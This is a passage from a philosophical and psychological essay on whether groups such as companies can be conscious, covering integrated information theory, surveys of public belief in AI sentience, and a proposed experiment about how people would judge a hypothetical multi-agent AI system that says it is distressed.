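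The argument doesn't depend on anyone finding a conscious country plausible. A reader who finds the conclusion incredible can reject materialism, or look for a criterion that includes mice and aliens but excludes countries. In a later post, *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel contrasts his view with that of Philip Pettit, who also accepts some kind of group consciousness but aims for a milder and less mysterious kind. Schwitzgebel says he isn't sure exactly what Pettit is committed to.

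### A theory that counts against conscious groups

List's argument that group agents lack experience doesn't rest on lay opinion either. He accepts that groups can be conscious in the sense of being *aware* of things. His university, he says, goes to sleep when its offices close for the vacation and would wake up if the press uncovered a scandal. He asks whether there is also something it is like to be the university.

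To answer the question, List turns to integrated information theory, which holds that a system's level of consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much the parts of a system depend on one another. In the simplified version List uses, a theorist divides the system into two parts, A and B, sets B's state at random, and calculates how uncertain A's next state becomes. The theorist then swaps A and B, repeats the calculation, and adds the two results. Φ is the total for the division that cuts the fewest links between the parts, after an adjustment for their size.

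Two switches make a simple example. If each switch reverses its own position at every step, setting one at random has no effect on the other, so Φ is zero. If each switch copies the other's last position, setting one at random makes the other completely unpredictable, which is one bit of uncertainty. This happens in both directions, so Φ is two bits.

The theory's supporters point out that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and argue that this is because it integrates less information. They also cite experiments in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse. The pulse sets off a complex response across the cortex in conscious people, but the response stays local or becomes uniform in people who have lost consciousness.

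List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a real organization. Large organizations consist of fairly self-contained units, so splitting one along departmental lines cuts relatively few links. Even a board of directors would still partly function if some members started acting at random, because the rest would follow procedures and respond sensibly. Individual people also do most of the information processing, and the connections between them add comparatively little. List concludes that a group agent's Φ is probably far below that of a mouse.

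Schwitzgebel uses the same theory to support the opposite conclusion. List thinks they disagree because Schwitzgebel uses a looser idea of integration, under which a country with a great deal of communication is highly integrated. The formal definition measures how much the two halves of a system depend on each other when it is divided where that dependence is weakest.

This argument hardly relies on the surveys. List mentions Knobe and Prinz's results only to say that they seem consistent with the view that groups have intentions but no consciousness, and adds in a footnote that the intuition may vary between cultures.

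He does rely on ordinary judgment in choosing a theory. He expects a good theory to count humans, chimpanzees and dogs as conscious, but not tables or combustion engines. He objects to theories on which consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states, partly because they seem to exclude most animals. But dogs and tables are paradigm cases, and he treats groups as an unusual case that the theory should decide. This seems sensible, since we have much better grounds for our opinions about dogs than for those about corporations.

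The theory is the weakest part of the argument. It remains controversial, and List estimates Φ for organizations from general considerations, because calculating it would require an exact diagram of how all the parts affect one another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that would do only mechanical arithmetic but have a very high Φ. List replies that his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. Even on his reading of the theory, a corporation might have a trace of consciousness, since its Φ would not be zero.

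The theory's exclusion postulate would also rule out conscious groups, and more directly. Under this rule, if one potentially conscious system contains another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. People presumably have a higher Φ than the groups they belong to, so they would be conscious and the groups would not. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017), which reports measurements of Φ in groups of people and computers, notes that the rule avoids the implication that groups might be conscious, which many people find unintuitive. Anyone who accepts the rule for that reason can't also use it as independent evidence against group consciousness. List doesn't need the rule, because his estimate of a low Φ is a separate argument. Schwitzgebel rejects the rule.

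### If belief itself requires consciousness

So far the dispute has been about whether people are right to deny that groups have feelings. People could also be mistaken in readily ascribing beliefs to groups. Overgaard and Salice (2019) argue in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* that nothing can have beliefs unless it can be conscious.

They start from the idea that believing something involves endorsing it, or taking it to be true. They then argue that people endorse only what they are disposed to affirm in a conscious judgment. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, because she would consciously judge it true if the question came up while she was awake. If a company can never make a conscious judgment, it has no such disposition and therefore no beliefs, however reliably it acts on information.

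The obvious reply is that belief requires only the ability to retrieve and use information, and that a company has this ability, as when its board consults its records. Philosophers call this ability access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness. Overgaard and Salice answer that their argument is about phenomenal consciousness, and that there may also be reasons to think that nothing could have access consciousness without any phenomenal consciousness.

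The argument depends largely on what endorsing a claim involves. A functionalist could say that if Acme builds a factory on the assumption that demand will rise, defends that forecast to its investors and revises its plans when the figures disappoint, then it endorses the claim that demand will rise. Overgaard and Salice would say this isn't enough, because there is nobody to whom the claim *seems* true. This is very close to the original disagreement about whether playing the right role is enough for a mental state, so their argument is unlikely to persuade a committed functionalist.

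If the argument works, it rules out both List's view that groups have beliefs without experience and Block's view of the Chinese nation. But it doesn't show that groups lack consciousness, because someone who was certain that companies literally have beliefs could accept the argument and conclude that companies are conscious.

If groups are not conscious, people who rate "Acme believes that its profits will rise" as natural would be accepting something false if they meant it literally, but not if they were thinking of Acme's managers. People's readiness to ascribe beliefs to companies is therefore no safer a guide than their reluctance to ascribe pain.

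Philosophers disagree about how much such talk matters. Margaret Gilbert holds that if people seriously and literally call something a belief, it is hard to argue that it isn't one. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, sets aside ordinary usage and the survey results and asks whether the states that social scientists call a group's beliefs are of the same natural kind as human beliefs. Two different minerals share the name "jade", and "belief" might likewise cover two different things. Rupert doubts that group beliefs and human beliefs are the same kind, because human beliefs belong to a dense network of perception, memory, fear and dreaming that a court or a company doesn't have.

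Overgaard and Salice leave open the possibility that companies could still have something like beliefs. They note that states that work like beliefs to some extent may be all that matters when philosophers ask whether groups can be accountable for what they do.

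## What the findings predict for AI companies and systems of many AI agents

Unlike Acme, an AI company sells a product that talks and may describe feelings when a customer asks about them. People can therefore have different opinions about the company's mind and the product's. The product may also be a group, since companies now build systems in which many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) divide up a large job. Researchers have often surveyed people about chatbots but have barely begun to study how people see systems of many agents.

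### How many people think that AI can feel

Estimates of how many people think AI is conscious range from about a tenth to two-thirds, mostly because researchers asked different questions.

The Sentience Institute, a research organization, runs a repeated US survey called AIMS. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2021 and 2023. For the 2024 wave, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a nationally representative sample with people from Prolific, a website many psychologists use to recruit participants. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no, and put the same questions to AI researchers. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?* describes a study in which the psychologists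 Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked only about ChatGPT. The international figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*.

| Source | Participants | What the researchers asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 wave | Representative US sample | Whether any existing AI is sentient | 20% yes |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 wave | 1,099, representative US sample | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
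| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 wave | 1,510 from Prolific | The same | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | 825 US adults | The chance that an AI system has subjective experience now | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | The same | Median 1%, mean 12% |
| Colombatto and Fleming, in the University of Waterloo release | 300 in the US | Whether ChatGPT could be conscious | About two-thirds said to some degree |
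| Collective Intelligence Project | Thousands, in over 70 countries | Whether an AI had ever truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36% yes |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks ChatGPT might be slightly conscious would be among Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds. The same person could tell Dreksler and colleagues that the chance is 5% and answer "not sure" in the AIMS survey. The international question asks about two experiences at once, and a chatbot can briefly seem conscious to someone who is certain that it isn't.

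The AIMS figures are the best guide to how many Americans hold a definite belief, because the samples were representative and people could say they weren't sure. They show no increase between 2023 and 2024, but chatbots have become far more capable since then, so the share may have changed. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran the survey again in 2025 but doesn't give the results.

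Two surveys from May 2026 are more recent but less direct. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Someone who thinks dogs feel but robots don't could agree, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how people see robots.

Elon University surveyed Americans who use AI for company, entertainment or personal advice, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 36% of them agreed that AI cares about their well-being and 43% that it understands them as a person. One respondent wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is good at making them feel as if it does. Another person with the same view might have agreed that AI cares about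 their well-being. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that the same words about a chatbot's consciousness can express different states of mind, and that nobody has studied this variety systematically. The sentences about Acme can also express different states of mind.

It is also unclear whether using chatbots makes people more likely to think that chatbots have feelings. Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they ascribed to it. But in the 2024 AIMS wave, 64% of the Prolific participants had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample, and fewer of the Prolific participants believed in sentient AI. Both results can be true, because the two AIMS samples differ in other ways, including education and religion. Many experiments recruit from Prolific and may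 therefore underestimate how much mind the wider public sees in AI.

Cultural differences look much larger for AI than they did for companies. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 93% to 100% of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that AI will always be a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in southern Europe. Such extreme figures may partly reflect small regional samples or how the statement sounded in each language.

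All these answers are probably about a single chatbot. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and chatbots were the most common answer, at 29% (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). None of the answers given by at least 3% of people was about teams of agents. So opinions about "AI" may not apply to a system with hundreds of parts.

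### Machines and corporations on the same scale

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) compared AI products with other things, including a corporation. They recruited 975 Americans through Prolific, and each rated 13 of 26 entities from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency (planning and self-control) and two measured experience (pleasure and pain, physical or emotional).

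Participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Even the AI with the highest experience score, a robot dog called Jennie, scored far below an ant. Agency scores were higher. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored about the same as a chicken.

Ladak and colleagues asked about pleasure and pain, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding that two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is somewhat conscious. People might think that a chatbot is aware of a conversation without thinking that anything hurts it. Sytsma and Machery's participants similarly said that a robot saw red but denied that it felt pain.

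Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the AIs on this measure of moral agency, about as high as a chimpanzee but lower than a corporation or an adult human. Cicero scored fairly low despite its planning. Participants may have been thinking about how much damage each machine could do, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't. Some may also have been blaming Tesla, since the car has its maker's name.

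In another experiment, which Ladak and colleagues summarize, Stuart and Kneer told people about a human, a corporation or a robot that decided to use a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. People gave the robot some blame, but less than they gave the human or the corporation. So people seem to consider machines less blameworthy than companies. But neither experiment had people judge both an AI system and the company that made it for the same accident.

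### Firms that rely on computers

People may see less feeling in an AI company than in other companies because they associate it with machines. Van Houwelingen and Stoelhorst (2023), in *Digital Is Different*, tested a version of this idea in four experiments with 819 participants in total. In the first, 124 business students read about GLOBO, a clothing retailer that sold either mainly in physical shops or only online, and then rated its capacities on Tang and Gray's scales.

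| GLOBO's business | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly physical shops | 48.7 | 58.7 |
| Online only | 31.0 | 59.7 |

Selling online rather than in shops lowered a retailer's experience score by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but did not reliably change its agency score (p = 0.83). The usual gap, with agency rated above experience, was therefore wider for the online retailer.

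The second experiment, with 242 students, used the same descriptions. Students who thought GLOBO less able to feel were less willing to buy from it, trusted it less, and were less willing to return an item sent to them by mistake. Van Houwelingen and Stoelhorst conclude that selling online weakens these attitudes by making the firm seem less able to feel. The evidence that this perception weakens the attitudes is correlational, as in the studies of sympathy. The later experiments suggest that the attitudes are also weaker because people expect to find it harder to treat a digital firm like a friend or neighbour.

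The effect on experience probably arises because students who imagine visiting a shop also imagine its staff. If they rated the shop's feelings partly by thinking of its staff, removing the staff from view would lower the rating without changing anyone's opinion of companies. Van Houwelingen and Stoelhorst similarly propose that people picture workers when they think of a traditional firm and computers when they think of a digital one.

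The retailer in these experiments also used websites, not AI. Strohminger and Jordan's study of mission statements offers closer evidence: people granted less legal personhood to a company that emphasized algorithms and automation. An AI company is an extreme case of both, but it isn't clear that the effect keeps growing. A firm whose chatbot talks warmly with millions of customers might seem less machinelike than a firm whose website only takes orders.

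### Predictions about AI companies

These findings support several predictions, none of which anyone appears to have tested on an AI company.

One prediction is that people will consider an AI company just as able to plan as any other company, but less able to feel than a firm with visible staff. The GLOBO experiments are the most direct evidence for this. The gap should narrow when reports focus on a particular person, because a photograph of the chief executive raised a manufacturer's rating for ability to feel by about half a point on Tang and Gray's seven-point scale.

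A second prediction is that people will blame an AI company when its products do harm but feel little sympathy when someone harms it, as Rai and Diermeier found for companies in general. Quintelier's participants thought it wrong to rob even a profit-seeking firm, so most people would probably condemn the theft of an AI company's most valuable software. But they should feel much less sorry for the company than for an author whose only manuscript had disappeared.

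A third prediction is that blame will also depend on how the company describes its product. People should blame an AI system more for an accident if its maker says that the system "decided" to act than if the maker says that the software produced an error. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) cites research that supports this prediction. In that research, people held an AI system responsible for creating realistic paintings, particularly when the description made the system sound human. However, the research was about credit for art, and blame may work differently.

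It is harder to predict whether the maker would then get less blame. Ladak and colleagues worry that responsibility could shift away from developers if people see a chatbot or car as a moral agent. This would happen if people had a fixed amount of blame to distribute, but they may not. Someone who learns that an employee acted recklessly may blame the employee more without blaming the employer any less, especially if the employer should have been supervising.

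Experimenters could easily create a trade-off by accident if they asked participants to divide 100 points of blame among the system, its maker and its user, because every point for the system would have to come from one of the others. Separate ratings from 0 to 100 would avoid this. Researchers could also count how often news reports of an accident name the system and how often they name the company, as Menon and colleagues did with rogue traders and their banks.

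Dreksler and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt that believing an AI has feelings will determine how people treat it. They asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Even then, people supported protecting the system far less than they supported protecting animals or the environment, and their support was closer to what they gave businesses. A strong majority still agreed that the system should be accountable for its actions. People might therefore treat an AI somewhat like they treat companies now, even if they believed it could suffer.

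### Predictions about systems with many agents

No published study seems to have tested whether people think a system of many AI agents could feel anything. The closest experiments are about groups of robots.

In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), people watched or operated a swarm of robots searching for something together. Changes in the swarm's behavior affected how warm and how competent people thought it was, but the speed of the individual robots affected neither. Participants preferred teams that seemed both warm and competent to teams that finished fastest. In *The Socially Invisible Robot* (2018), people compared pairs of videos of simulated robot groups that differed in how much they moved as a single unit. They judged how friendly, creepy and unnerving the groups seemed, and how comfortable they would feel near them.

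Both experiments suggest that people form impressions of a robot group as a whole. But "warm" here means well-meaning or friendly, and people can call a group of robots friendly without thinking it has feelings. Viewers in Bloom and Veres's study likewise saw purpose in clusters of shapes on a screen.

Findings on other groups suggest that people will ascribe more feeling to a system that speaks as a single agent and expresses emotion than to an unnamed collection of agents doing the same work. Tanibe and colleagues found that students in Tokyo rated close-knit groups about half a point higher for experience than loose ones on a five-point scale. Ladak and colleagues mention an earlier study of 11 design features, in which expressing emotion was among the strongest influences on whether people thought an AI deserved moral concern.

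Expressing feelings in words may do little to make a system seem able to feel. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 58% of people found it convincing when an AI adapted its behaviour, for example by gradually changing its tone, while 37% found statements of empathy convincing. A system that changes how it works when something goes wrong should therefore seem more able to feel than one that only says it is distressed.

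The difference might still be small in absolute terms. If people initially rate an AI's capacity for feelings about as low as a rock's, even a large relative increase could leave the system rated below an ant.

Seeing more mind in the whole system may also lead people to see less in each agent, as Waytz and Young found with student clubs. In Tokyo this trade-off appeared for agency but not for experience, so the prediction applies mainly to planning and deciding. A trade-off in feelings would also be hard to detect, because people credit a single AI with so little feeling that the rating could hardly fall further.

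### Where a system of agents is unlike a company

Everybody knows that the people in a company have feelings, but most people doubt that the programs that make up an AI system feel anything. This difference limits how far we can apply the research on companies to AI, but it also makes AI systems useful for studying how people think about groups.

If someone said a system of agents was distressed but denied that any single agent could be, the distributive reading would not explain the answer. The metonymic reading might, since the system's name could stand for the company that runs it or the engineers who look after it. A follow-up question about who is distressed would help rule this out.

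Tang and Gray's participants felt more sympathy for a struggling business when they thought about the people in it. Describing each agent in a multi-agent system should increase sympathy much less, because it would give readers more detail but nobody obvious to feel sorry for.

The suggestion that people deny feelings to minds made of other minds applies to a system of AI agents only if people think the agents have minds. Someone who regards the agents as ordinary software doesn't have this reason to deny that the system feels. On this explanation alone, people who attribute the least mind to the individual agents should object least to the idea that the system has feelings. They probably won't be the most willing to accept it, because they are likely to have other reasons for doubting that software can feel.

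It may not be clear how many members a system of AI agents has. A firm with 200 employees contains 200 people, but 200 agents could be copies of one program with different instructions, and people may disagree about whether that makes 200 minds, one mind or none. Researchers studying the effect of composition would have to tell participants how separate the agents are.

### A system that says it is distressed

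Imagine that a shipping firm manages its freight with Marlow, a system of 200 agents. Some check customs forms, others quote prices or track containers, and one writes all the messages to staff. For a week, two departments give contradictory orders about the same cargo. Marlow then writes: "I am distressed. I cannot carry out both sets of instructions."

If a newspaper reported that Marlow was distressed, readers could take this to be about the system itself, most of its 200 agents, or the agent that wrote the message. Some might think the shipping firm's staff were distressed. Others might take "distressed" to mean only that the system wasn't working properly.

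Each explanation for why people deny feelings to groups implies something different about Marlow. The table shows what each would imply if it were the only explanation.

| Explanation | Would people say that Marlow is distressed? | What should make them more willing |
|---|---|---|
| No living body | No | Running Marlow on living nerve cells |
| Made of other minds | No, if they think that each agent has a mind | Describing Marlow as a single program |
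| Can't behave as if it feels | To some extent, because it says so | Having Marlow refuse contradictory jobs and ask for help |
| Lacks surface cues | More readily at first glance than on reflection | Giving Marlow a face and asking for quick answers |
| Cold members and goals | No, because moving freight is businesslike work | Giving Marlow the job of comforting lonely people |
| Missing context | Yes, if they know the story | Saying what Marlow is distressed about |

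Evidence about robots and chatbots suggests that people will strongly deny that Marlow is in physical pain, whatever it says. They will probably agree that it believes the orders conflict, just as they readily ascribe beliefs to companies. Ratings of its distress will probably fall between the two and depend most on how much of the story people know and what Marlow does next. The prediction about distress is the least certain, because ratings of a firm's emotions have varied so much with the wording of the question.

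A company that wanted to show that the public believes its system has feelings could therefore ask people how distressed Marlow is, and one that wanted to show the opposite could ask whether Marlow can feel distress at all.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could test four of these ideas by changing what Marlow is made of and what it does. Every participant would read the same story, with the same name and the same message, but about one of four versions of Marlow:

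- one large program running on ordinary computers
- 200 programs on ordinary computers, each of which reasons separately and sometimes disagrees with the others
- one large program running on living nerve cells grown in a laboratory
- an office of 200 human clerks who send messages under the name Marlow

Marlow would send its message in all eight stories. In four, it would carry on as before, and in the other four, it would slow down, turn away contradictory jobs and repeatedly ask for help.

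Participants would then rate whether Marlow can feel distress, whether it can feel physical pain and whether it believes the orders conflict. Next, they would answer the same questions about one of its parts, if it has any. Finally, they would say in their own words who, if anyone, was distressed. This question has to come last because it might prompt people to distinguish between Marlow and its parts.

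Comparing 200 separate programs with one would test whether people object to minds made of other minds. If participants rated the 200 programs lower on distress but not on belief, that would be the first clear evidence that composition helps to explain the asymmetry. The researchers would need to check that participants thought the 200 programs had minds of some kind, because otherwise finding no difference would prove little.

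Comparing computers with nerve cells tests whether living material affects people's ratings. If nerve cells raised ratings of pain but not of distress, this would support the view that people deny different feelings for different reasons. Comparing the two kinds of behaviour tests whether people want to see distress affect what Marlow does as well as what it says.

The researchers would need roughly 175 people for each version of Marlow, or 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two versions. The chief executive's photograph had an effect of about that size. The researchers would need about four times as many people to test, for example, whether behaviour has a larger effect for a system of 200 programs than for a single program, if that difference were also 0.3. A representative sample would be better than one from Prolific, because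 the two kinds of sample differed so much in the AIMS survey.

The version with human clerks would be the most informative about companies. The clerks and the 200 programs do the same work, send the same message and form a group of the same size. If people rated the office much more able to feel distress than the system of programs, then much of the feeling they ascribe to ordinary companies probably comes from the people inside them. The gap could also arise because clerks have living bodies and programs don't, but then the nerve cells should raise ratings too. If the nerve cells didn't raise ratings, and most participants wrote that the clerks were the ones distressed, the distributive reading would best explain what people mean when they say that a company feels something.
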